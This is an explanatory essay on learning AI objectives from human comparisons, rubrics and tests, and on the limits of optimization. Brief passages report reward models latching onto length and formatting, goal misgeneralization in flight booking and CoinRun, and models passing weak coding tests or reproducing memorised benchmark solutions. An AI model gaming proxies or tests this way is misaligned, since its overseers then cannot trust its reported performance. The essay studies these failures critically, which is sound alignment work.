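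Bowling and colleagues cite a proof by Miura that Markov rewards with several components can express strictly more tasks than single-number rewards, and add that the extra tasks must break at least one of the five conditions. *LEMUR* (2026) applies rewards with several components to learning from human feedback. Standard training turns people's comparisons into one reward, which can mix up different criteria. LEMUR instead learns a separate reward for each kind of feedback and trains a set of policies that balance these rewards differently, so someone then has to choose among the policies.

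## Can an algorithm learn a value that nobody can write down as a formula?

A traveller may not know how many euros a quiet carriage is worth but still know which of two journeys she would rather repeat. Much of modern AI relies on such judgments. People compare options, and an algorithm fits a formula to their comparisons. That formula then serves as the objective function, so nobody has to write one down. However, many formulas fit the same comparisons, and they can give different rankings of options that nobody has compared yet.

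### Scores from comparisons

The usual model comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every option a hidden score r and assumes that people choose the higher-scoring option more reliably when the gap is larger:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

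Suppose a traveller picks the train over the flight 73% of the time, and the flight over the coach 88% of the time. The model then scores the train 1 above the flight and the flight 2 above the coach. The train is therefore 3 above the coach, so the model predicts, without data on that pair, that she will pick the train over the coach 95% of the time. If she actually picks the train only 70% of the time, the model is wrong about her, because no set of scores fits all three results.

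*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the more general Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses option c with probability proportional to e^(βU(c)). U(c) is how good the option is for the person, and β sets how consistently they choose better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with βU in place of r.

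The scores therefore mix how much better an option is with how consistently people choose it. If a traveller picks the train every time, the fitted gap grows without limit, even if she likes the train only slightly more. When the answers come from a crowd, a gap of 1 could mean that everyone mildly prefers the train, or that 73 people in 100 are sure about the train and 27 are just as sure about the flight.

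### From a reward model to a trained system

Developers of language models turn comparisons into a trained system in four steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person marks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for each pair is −log P(better answer preferred). It is 0.31 if the reward model puts the better answer 1 point ahead, and 1.31 if it puts the worse answer 1 point ahead.
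4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, but it is a proxy, and training too hard against it eventually makes the answers worse. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. If the answers raters preferred were usually longer, "longer is better" explains their choices about as well as whatever they had in mind.

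### The assistant that books expensive night flights

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of this problem. An assistant learns Alice's flight preferences from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant instead learns the weights 1, −5 and 2.

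| Past choice | Cost | Stops | Night | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, chosen | 7 | 0 | Yes | **−10** | **9** |
| First, rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First, rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second, chosen | 8 | 0 | Yes | **−11** | **10** |
| Second, rejected | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second, rejected | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

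Both sets of weights predict both choices correctly, because Alice took the only non-stop flight each time and both sets penalize stops heavily. Her choices provide little evidence about her preferences on price or night flying, so the assistant can get a perfect score on its training data with weights that favor higher prices and night flights.

The mistake appears when Alice can choose between two non-stop flights. Suppose one costs 4 and leaves during the day, and the other costs 8 and leaves at night. Her own weights give them scores of −4 and −11, but the learned weights give them 4 and 10, so the assistant books the night flight. If she had been shown this pair during training, her choice would have ruled out the learned weights.

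It would not have ruled out every wrong answer, because weights of 0.5, −5 and −3, which describe someone who likes high prices and hates night flights, also fit all three choices. Two simpler questions work better. A choice between non-stop day flights costing 4 and 8 shows whether she prefers to pay less, and a choice between a day flight and a night flight at the same price shows whether she minds flying at night. To find how much more she would pay to avoid a night flight, the assistant could raise the price of the day flight until she no longer cares which she gets. With her true weights, that happens when the day flight costs 3 more than the night flight.

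More varied training data helped in Shah and colleagues' experiments too. In the video game *CoinRun*, a system trained on levels with the coin always at the far right learned to run to the end of the level, and usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. Placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level was enough to teach the system to find it anywhere. Shah and colleagues also list InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons. Its developers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it learned to be informative even when the information was harmful. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show this failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

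More comparisons cannot help with a feature the assistant does not record. Suppose Alice avoids one airline because its seats hurt her back, but the assistant records only price, stops and time of day. It can only use those three features to explain her choices, and may give all three the wrong weights.

### Shi and Knox's three steps

People therefore still have to decide what a learned formula can depend on. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for this that is meant to work for people with no training in AI.

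The designer starts from a description of the task in ordinary language, lists every objective, and asks why each one matters until they reach objectives that matter for their own sake. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic and roadworks matters because it saves time, and driving safely and smoothly matters because it reduces collisions and passenger discomfort. The designer then finds at least one measurable outcome variable for each of these fundamental objectives, such as trip duration in seconds for time.

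This usually produces more variables than the formula needs, so the second step removes the redundant ones. The designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which and assigns each a measurement cost. A variable is covered if the formula includes it, or if it has direct causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. The program looks for the set of variables with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer wants to account for. Shi and Knox prove that this is equivalent to finding the narrowest bottleneck in a network of pipes, which standard algorithms do quickly.

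Suppose passenger satisfaction depends on trip duration and hard braking. Surveying passengers costs 10, timing the trip costs 1 and recording the braking costs 2, so the program drops the survey and measures the two causes for 3. If cabin noise also affects satisfaction and costs 9 to measure, measuring all three causes costs 12 and the survey is cheaper. If the designer forgets to include noise in the diagram, the program will still measure only duration and braking, and the car won't be optimized to be quiet.

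The third step is to find the weights by asking a traveller questions. Each question describes two imaginary trips, and each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights. Suppose an hour is worth between 0 and 40 euros to her. The first question is whether she would pay 20 euros to arrive an hour earlier. If she says yes, the next is whether she would pay 30. Five answers narrow the range to 1.25 euros, and ten narrow it to about 4 cents. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

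Each question in Shi and Knox's method divides only the range that is left, so the answers can never contradict one another. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also hides mistakes. If an hour is worth 12 euros to the traveller but she carelessly says yes to the first question, the range becomes 20 to 40. Even if she answers every later question honestly, the program settles on 20. The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes but needs more answers to average them out. Shi and Knox prove results about their method but do not test it on people, so it is hard to know how much such mistakes would matter in practice.

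### Does every objective have a measurable variable?

In the first step, Shi and Knox assume that every fundamental objective has a set of measurable variables that "captures" it, meaning that some calculation on those variables approximates the objective well enough. The rest of the procedure depends on this assumption. If no such set exists, they suggest that the designer consider redefining the objective. This avoids much of the problem, since a designer who replaces "a pleasant journey" with "a short journey" because only the second is measurable has dropped the original value before optimization begins.

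Their own examples show how hard the assumption is to meet. To measure progress toward fewer collisions, they suggest peak acceleration or jerk, which is how quickly acceleration changes. But an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian produces a high reading, while a car that rolls slowly into a cyclist may produce a low one. For discomfort, they suggest a passenger satisfaction score based on ratings, which may only rank rides and may also reflect the fare or the weather.

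They offer three remedies. A designer can divide an objective into more concrete parts, which should work fairly well for comfort, since noise, heat and legroom are all measurable. It works less well for an idea such as fairness, because people disagree about what the parts are. A designer can also replace a variable that is unavailable during training with one of its causes. Finally, a designer can use several proxies, so that a system can raise all of them only by doing roughly what people want. This fails if the proxies share an error. In the hospital case, a second measure based on spending would still have missed patients who could not get to a doctor.

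The procedure is still useful when the assumption fails, because the designer has to name each objective and its variable side by side. This makes an objective with a poor variable easy to see, whereas in a formula that someone adjusted by trial and error, that objective may not appear at all.

### Learning what travellers value from their routes

An algorithm can learn from people's behaviour instead of their answers to questions. This is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because the algorithm starts from behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it.

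*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much each traveller cares about different values. The method first learns what each value means from experts who say how much better one route is than another for that value alone. It then learns how much weight each traveller gives each value from the routes they take.

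In the paper's introductory example, a short route through a city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. She takes the motorway because its total is higher, even though it scores lower on efficiency, the value she cares about more.

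The method was tested on a road network based on Shanghai's, with ten simulated travellers who weighed fuel use, comfort and time differently. The program learned to choose the same routes as each traveller, apart from ties, but it did not always find that traveller's weights.

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One traveller's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

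This traveller does not care about fuel, but the program infers that she does. Fast roads in the network also tend to save fuel, so her routes look much the same whether she wants to save only time or both time and fuel. In a second test, with simulated firefighters, the program recovered the weights almost perfectly.

Even with the wrong weights, the program predicted the better of two randomly chosen routes for this traveller 95% of the time on this road network. The wrong weights could do more harm if speed and fuel use were no longer linked. For example, a new mountain road might take 1 unit of time and 3 units of fuel, while an equally comfortable valley road takes 1.5 units of time and 1 of fuel. Her true weights give costs of 0.67 for the mountain road and 1.01 for the valley road, so she would take the mountain road. The learned weights give 0.89 and 0.82, so the program would send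 her through the valley. As with Alice's flights, the program needs data from a choice where the two explanations predict different options.

The simulation also made the task easier than it would be with real people, because the travellers always took the best route by their own values and weighed those values in the simple way the program assumed. The method assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true in a multicultural society, and that nobody has yet tested the method on real sequences of decisions. Their "sustainability" was fuel use, one of the quantities already available to the program. The result is good evidence that a program can infer trade-offs among measured quantities, but much weaker evidence that it can learn a value nobody has measured.

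### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can avoid learned scores. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. The reward is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. Developers call this a verifiable reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that its usefulness depends on having a correct answer to check against.

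Medical advice and essays have no such answer. One way to score them is to ask another language model, known as a model judge, for a rating from 1 to 10. The judge can do this with no further help, or compare the answer with a reference answer by an expert. Another way is to give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that particular request. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as

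reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion.

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind, the essential one being to tell the person to call an ambulance. An answer that leaves this out but meets the other three criteria scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. An answer that misses only the important criterion scores 0.76. The ranking is right, but the gap is small for such a serious omission. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and letting it choose a single rating. This worked best overall, although nobody can see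 how the judge weighed the criteria.

### How well rubrics work

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 medical requests and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with scoring rubrics written by physicians. The training methods differed in what information the judge received. The first row is a comparison method that used no judge and trained the model to imitate expert answers.

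| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a rating, with no other help | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge uses a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

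The best rubric method beats the unaided judge by 12 percentage points, but just showing the judge a reference answer provides almost 8 of those points, and the rubric adds about 4 more. Without a reference answer, rubrics do only 0.3 points better than the reference answer alone, although the paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from expert knowledge, and the rubric is a good way to use it.

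The test may also favour training with rubrics, because HealthBench uses rubrics and the same model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers in both training and testing. A system that learned to write answers this model scores highly would do well in both. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026) describes a similar problem with image generators, where the automatic measures used for testing may share the assumptions of those used in training, so scores on both can improve while users see no improvement.

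Two other results in *Rubrics as Rewards* are less open to this objection. Models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with an unaided judge on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Gunjal and colleagues also showed judges pairs of medical answers, one that a practitioner had approved and one that the researchers had altered. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most.

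Rubrics can also help where automatic checks exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a 2026 study that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining them worked better than using either alone. Another study used rubrics to penalize faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have missed.

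### Broken tests for coding ability

Software tests look like the clearest case of a verifiable reward, because a test either passes or fails. In 2026, OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks to examine whether passing the tests means that the code is correct.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, an AI system reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a later review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

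In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another, the description covered one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked whether two others were fixed.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult problems, not to the whole benchmark, as The Decoder reported. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The number of flawed problems among the other 362 is unknown. If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best systems had already reached 80.9%.

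Some models had seen answers before they were tested. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to criticize the benchmark, since leaked problems can raise its rivals' scores. However, the audit's examples are specific enough for outsiders to check, and they include OpenAI's own model.

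OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

The best system's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. The system must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some of these passes may have been deserved, since a broken task can still be solvable, but others may have been incomplete repairs that the tests were too weak to reject. Engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

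Both audits examined tests of finished systems, but developers also use this kind of test as a reward in training. A test that is too strict leaves some correct solutions unrewarded, but one that is too weak is more dangerous because it rewards incomplete work, and the system learns to produce more of it. People or AI agents had to read each task carefully to find either fault, so a verifiable reward still depends on judgment about whether the test measures the right thing.

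### Keeping the system unsure of the objective

In all these methods, the system ends up with one formula and optimizes it. Alternatively, the system can treat any formula as evidence about what people want, and take its remaining uncertainty into account when it acts.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which applies this idea to formulas that people write themselves. The system assumes that the designer chose a formula because it led to good results in the situations she had in mind. Suppose she tests a trip planner only on trains with similar emissions and tells it to minimize price. Price alone works well there, whether or not she cares about carbon. When flights appear among the options, the planner should therefore remain unsure how much carbon matters to her, and either prefer trips that are acceptable under every plausible formula or ask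 her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and a system work together over time toward the person's objective, which only the person knows. The system learns the objective from what the person does, so the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the system.

Alice's assistant shows why such a system would ask questions. Suppose it considers her true weights and the wrong ones equally likely, and must choose between the day flight at 4 and the night flight at 8. The day flight scores −4 or 4, an average of 0, and the night flight scores −11 or 10, an average of −0.5, so without asking, it should book the day flight. If it asks first, it will book the day flight for −4 in one case and the night flight for 10 in the other, an average of 3. Asking raises the expected score by 3 points,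 so the assistant should ask unless the interruption would bother her more than that.

The result of this calculation depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all the wrong weights by ten would not change any choice they predict, so nobody can tell from Alice's past bookings which version is right. But the multiplication would raise the night flight's average to 44.5 and the day flight's to 18, and the assistant would book the night flight if it could not ask. The designer therefore needs a convention for comparing the scales of different formulas. Shi and Knox, for instance, treat weights that differ only in scale as the same.

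A more serious limit is that the system can be uncertain only about which of its candidate formulas is right. If none of them accounts for painful seats, the assistant will never ask Alice about them. Once she has answered enough questions about price, stops and night flights, it will stop asking and confidently book uncomfortable flights.

The system also needs to know how people's choices relate to what they want. Tan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that shows how hard this is to learn from behaviour. An Alice who likes high prices, stops and night flights, but always books the flight she likes least, would make the same bookings as the real Alice. That explanation is absurd only because we already know something about people. Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably rule out such explanations.

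Tan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people use limited time and attention sensibly. A system would then treat a hurried choice as weaker evidence than a considered one. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is still an assumption that the system cannot infer from people's choices alone.

### Are preferences a good stand-in for values?

Tan and colleagues object more broadly to all of these methods. A preference records only that someone ranks one option above another, and without the reason, a system cannot determine how the preference applies to new cases. Alice's past choices of train over plane are consistent with wanting to pollute less and with being afraid of flying. An old diesel train may not appeal to her if her reason is pollution, but it may suit her well if her reason is fear of flying.

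In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are the wrong place to start. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options separately by each value, such as honesty or helpfulness. The person then weighs the values against each other where possible, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, and finally decides. They also argue that systems should aim to meet the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than satisfy whatever preferences a user has.

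One reply is that the objection matters less for narrow tasks. Tan and colleagues accept learned rewards where people are willing to trade off their values against each other, and many travellers probably are when they book a flight. The objection is stronger against a general assistant, which has to act in situations that nobody anticipated when collecting the comparisons.

Another reply is that a designer could add values to the formula as inputs, including "helpful" as a feature just as a trip planner includes price. Tan and colleagues think this is not enough, because to judge whether an action was helpful, a system has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. They also note that a single formula would still assume that people can always trade one value against another.

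Defenders of learning from comparisons can also ask how a system would learn what a good assistant does. Presumably people would have to judge examples, and a program could fit a model to their judgments, much as it does now. Tan and colleagues would answer that it matters what people are asked. "Which answer is more honest?" asks them to judge by one standard, while "Which answer do you prefer?" mixes honesty with style, length and flattery. This seems right, and acting on it doesn't require giving up comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask their experts about one value at a time, and rubrics list separate criteria.

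Language models are another source of information about values, because they learn from text in which people use and argue about words such as "honest" and "kind". Tan and colleagues think that models may learn roughly what such words mean, though in 2024 they considered them too weak at combining concepts to serve as models of human judgment on their own. A model judge with a rubric already depends on such knowledge. When a criterion asks whether an answer "shows empathy", nobody has written a formula for empathy, so the judge applies what it has learned from human writing. Developers can check whether it applies the word as people would only by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts.

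## Who should choose the objective, and when is it better not to optimize?

Developers who check a program against human judgments have to decide whose judgments to use. A bus line's passengers, its owners and the people who live along the route may each prefer a different timetable, and a program can optimize for any group's preference. Some critics think that certain choices should not be made by formula. Defenders of quantification reply that people who decide without a formula also trade values off against each other, but nobody can see how much of one value they give up for another.

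### The case for a rough number

The mathematician George Dantzig worked on planning for the US Air Force in the 1940s, when its problems had too many possible solutions for anyone to compare. According to The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*, he complained that leaders claimed to have considered every alternative when they had used experience and "mature judgment" to rule most of them out. Nobody could trace how their actions served the stated goal. Dantzig's simplex algorithm could find the best plan, but only after the planners had written down a precise objective. The historian Theodore Porter found that governments turned to statistics for a similar reason, to rely less on leaders' subjective judgment.

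Defenders can also argue that leaving a value out of the objective gives it a weight of zero, so the omission is not neutral. An optimizer then tends to push the omitted attribute to its minimum wherever lowering it improves a counted one. For this reason, decision analysts such as Bell, Keeney and Raiffa warned against ignoring intangibles.

The argument holds exactly when the formula lacks only one value. Suppose the true cost of a trip is its price plus w euros for each kilogram of CO2. A planner that ignores carbon uses 0 in place of w, and any estimate between 0 and w does at least as well. If the estimate changes the planner's choice, the new trip emits less, and the reduction in emissions is worth the extra fare at the estimated price and worth even more at the true one.

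Overestimating the social cost of carbon does more harm than leaving it out only if the estimate is far too high. Suppose the true cost is 20 cents a kilogram and a train emits 100 kg less than a flight, which is worth 20 euros. A planner that ignores carbon picks the flight even if the train costs only one cent more, and so loses almost 20 euros. A planner that uses 40 cents a kilogram will pay up to 40 euros extra for the train, so it also loses at most 20 euros. This is a strong argument for including the social cost of carbon even when its value is disputed.

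Adding a missing value to the formula helps only if the rest of the formula is right and measuring the value does not change it. In the four-trip example, adding a carbon charge while still ignoring travel time could send the traveller on a fifteen-hour coach journey that was worse than the cheapest flight.

### A stapler for $15.79

Alexis Tsoukias, a CNRS research professor, gave CNRS News an example of unintended harm. A stapler company used an algorithm to set its prices and was surprised to find them much higher in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. He explained that stores there sold fewer competing products, so the algorithm set the maximum price.

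The example appears to go back to a Wall Street Journal investigation of December 2012, although several details differ. The company was Staples, an office-supply retailer, and the competition came from other chains' stores. TheBlaze's *Think You're Getting a Good Deal?* (2012) quotes the Journal's example of a stapler that cost one online customer $15.79 and another $14.29, a difference of about 10%.

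The Wall Street Journal tested Staples.com's prices for every ZIP code in the country 20 times, according to Consumerist's *Staples.com & Others Charge You Different Prices Based On Where You Live* (2012). Consumerist's writer found that he would get the discount 85% of the time at his Philadelphia address and always at his old Brooklyn apartment, which faced an Office Depot. VentureBeat reports that being within 20 miles of a rival's store affected the price most. Areas that tended to get the discount also had higher average incomes. Staples attributed the differences to rent, labor, distribution and other costs, according to BGR's *Online Retailers Caught Using 'Discriminatory' Practices To Target Shopping Discounts*.

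The Journal tested the site from outside, so it could establish a pattern in the prices but not what Staples was trying to maximize. An invented example shows how a search for profit could produce the pattern without using income data. Suppose each stapler costs the retailer $10, and two areas of equal size differ only in how many customers a higher price drives away.

| Area | Buyers at $14.29 | Profit | Buyers at $15.79 | Profit |
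|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival store nearby | 100 | **$429** | 60 | $347.40 |
| No rival nearby | 100 | $429 | 90 | **$521.10** |

The program charges less where there is a rival. If poorer areas have fewer stores, their residents pay more.

Requiring the same price everywhere might not help residents of the poorer area. Across both areas, the higher price of $15.79 brings in $868.50 and the lower one $858, so the retailer would charge everyone the higher price. Residents of the poorer area would pay as much as before, and everyone else would pay more. If 45 customers near the rival left instead of 40, the lower price would be more profitable, and residents of the poorer area would pay less under the rule.

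This case is evidence against careless optimization. The retailer could have compared its prices with local incomes, as the Journal did, and then decided how much profit to give up for fairer prices. But someone had to notice that fairness was at stake before anyone could measure it, even roughly.

### Carissimo and Korecki's three limits

Carissimo and Korecki (2023) argue more broadly in *Limits of Optimization* that optimization has three requirements, each of which leads to a limit. It needs a model, which is a simplified description of the options, and an objective that ranks those options. Optimizing must also leave both the model and the objective unchanged.

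The object limit concerns the model. Psychologists who study life success treat a correlation with IQ above 0.5 as strong, but predictions based on it are far less accurate than those of a physics model. Societies are also open systems, so factors outside the model affect them. Some systems can be predicted only by running a full simulation, and an important effect may appear only after the simulation stops. These are good reasons not to trust a result too much, but a minister who decides by judgment also relies on an incomplete picture of society and cannot see further ahead.

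Optimization cannot supply its own goal (the objective limit). A model describes what is or might be, and people still have to decide what ought to be. Carissimo and Korecki add that designers who want to optimize may prefer models with measurable goals and neglect values such as trust, friendship and love. A careful designer can avoid this. The need to rank every pair of options is harder to avoid, and it is a reason not to optimize at all when two options are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

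Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that ambitious objectives can mislead. If a robot learns to walk by increasing the distance it covers, falling on its face may count as progress while bending its legs does not, even though walking requires it. But this objection applies to searches that accept only immediate improvements. The objective still correctly ranks a robot that walks above one that falls, so a better search could solve the problem.

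The process limit arises when optimizing changes the options or how people view them. In Carissimo and Korecki's example, someone weighs each fish in an aquarium to find the heaviest, but handling makes some fish defecate and others overeat, which changes their weights. Something similar happens with the SAT, a US university entrance test. Once students know about the test, they prepare for it or cheat, and those who can pay for tutoring gain an advantage. The people who use the scores may then no longer want to select by them.

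People can adapt to the formula used to judge them, and this is the hardest limit to overcome with a better formula because they can adapt to the new one too. They can also adapt to any other known standard, including an interview, but a formula applied to everyone gives them a more precise target. Measuring again afterward can reveal the change, but it cannot restore the conditions before the test.

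Carissimo and Korecki suggest evolution and the economy as models for alternatives to optimization, because both produce useful results without a fixed final goal. But they offer no method based on either, so a city that needs a bus timetable by September couldn't use their suggestion to make one. Markets can also easily fail to account for pollution and other harms to third parties.

### Six neglected problems

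Laufer and colleagues say explicitly that the choices involved in optimization are not inevitably harmful. They list six problems that people may neglect:

| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified values | A city treats access to transport as a condition when it should be the goal | Reconsider the objective and constraints |
| Poor decision boundaries | An authority sets tolls and carpool lanes separately, although each affects the other | Decide them together |
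| Neglect of other people's interests | A board without union members pays out earnings to investors | Give employees a vote |
| Bad labels or measurements | An investment program favours assets whose returns it overestimates | Allow for measurement error |
| Faulty solution steps | A firm calls an approximate answer optimal | State how far it may be from the optimum |
| "Optimal" used as a justification | An official calls a policy optimal without naming its goal | Name the goal and who chose it |

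Most of these are mistakes that a careful team can correct. Neglecting other people's interests is different because the designers may know whom they are leaving out, and a more accurate model would not give those people, such as a company's employees, a say in choosing the objective.

Laufer and colleagues' example of city transport shows why it matters whether a value enters as an objective or a constraint. A private company may maximize profit while meeting a contract to serve poor neighbourhoods. A public agency may maximize access while staying within its budget. Suppose there are four possible bus routes:

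| Route | Daily profit (euros) | Low-income residents served |
|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 100 |
| Centre | 300 | 200 |
| South | −200 | 600 |
| East | −400 | 900 |

If the contract requires the company to serve at least 800 low-income residents, the company runs the first three routes, earns 600 euros a day and serves 900. If the agency only has to avoid a loss, it runs all four routes and serves 1,800. The agency's plan reaches twice as many people, although both plans reflect the same two values and the same facts.

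The city could get the company to adopt the agency's plan by requiring it to serve 1,800 residents. A constraint can therefore work as well as an objective, but whoever sets it has to know what is achievable. If the city underestimates how many residents can be served, the company has no reason to correct the mistake.

### A place at university

Bellenguez told CNRS News that Parcoursup, France's national admissions platform, maintains a certain share of scholarship students on courses, which is often well received. The platform also takes into account more disputed factors, such as academic field and location. Its results have led to many protests, including one in Paris in May 2024.

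Suppose a course with ten places admits students by grades, but at least two must have scholarships. If only one of the top ten applicants has a scholarship, the next-best scholarship student replaces the lowest-ranked of the ten who doesn't have one. If three of the top ten have scholarships, the rule changes nothing. A program can apply this rule perfectly, but it cannot determine whether the minimum should be two or four, or whether applicants who live nearby should get priority.

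Tsoukias calls such choices political and attributes them to the person who programs the machine. He is right, but a committee reading every application by hand would face the same choices, as would a ministry holding a lottery. Political choices are therefore not in themselves a reason to avoid formulas. A published quota also gives protesters something definite to dispute. The danger is that officials present the result as a technical finding or keep the criteria secret.

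### Conversations at the water cooler

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, focus on people affected by a decision whose goals are not included in the objective. They treat the effects on these people as externalities, the economists' term for harms or benefits to third parties. In their main example, a company assigns employees time slots at the water cooler to reduce waiting. Employees then lose the informal conversations in which they share ideas and build trust. Losing these conversations may eventually harm the company and its customers too, although some employees may enjoy the greater privacy.

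Nokhiz and colleagues attribute the mistake to ignorance, because the company did not know what the conversations were worth. They distinguish ignorance from error, such as when a hiring program treats biased past decisions as a reliable guide, and from short-sightedness, such as when a firm raises this quarter's sales at the expense of later ones.

Their remedy is to quantify more, by adding to the objective a benefit for each pair of employees in the same slot and a separation penalty for each pair in different slots. Suppose four employees share two slots, and the waiting penalty in each slot is the square of the number of people in it. Splitting them two and two gives a total waiting penalty of 8, while putting all four together gives 16 but keeps four more pairs in contact. If the benefit and separation penalty for a pair add up to more than 2, the best schedule puts everyone in one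 slot, which defeats the purpose of having slots.

This is a good example of how a rough number can correct an omission but still miss something. Nokhiz and colleagues count conversations mainly for their effect on productivity, so a friendship that doesn't help the company would count for nothing, even if the friends value it highly. Their example also takes the employees' goals from earlier research, which is no substitute for asking them. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that finding every affected group remains difficult and that their method cannot settle conflicts such as whether to displace a household to save an hour of road construction.

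### Objectives, information and principals

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix distinguishes three ways an AI system can fail its principals, his term for the people who delegate a task or whose interests are at stake. The objective may be a poor proxy, the principals may lack information about the system, or the system may serve some of them at the expense of others.

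His example of predictive policing involves all three. Police want to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where officers already patrol. More patrols then produce more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. The people who live in heavily policed areas are the least able to inspect or correct the system. Better crime data would improve the objective but would not give those residents a say.

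LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, and that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve it. Regulators and safety boards can limit which objectives developers use, audits and incident reports can spread information, and public consultation can widen the group whose interests count. He doubts that a fair procedure is enough, because people can fairly agree on a bad proxy and then lack the information to discover the mistake.

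He also claims that, for sufficiently complex goals, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, because anyone with a reliable measure of the gap could use it to build a better objective. This claim is too strong, since the study of the hospital algorithm had no perfect measure of need but still showed that patients with equal risk scores differed greatly in health.

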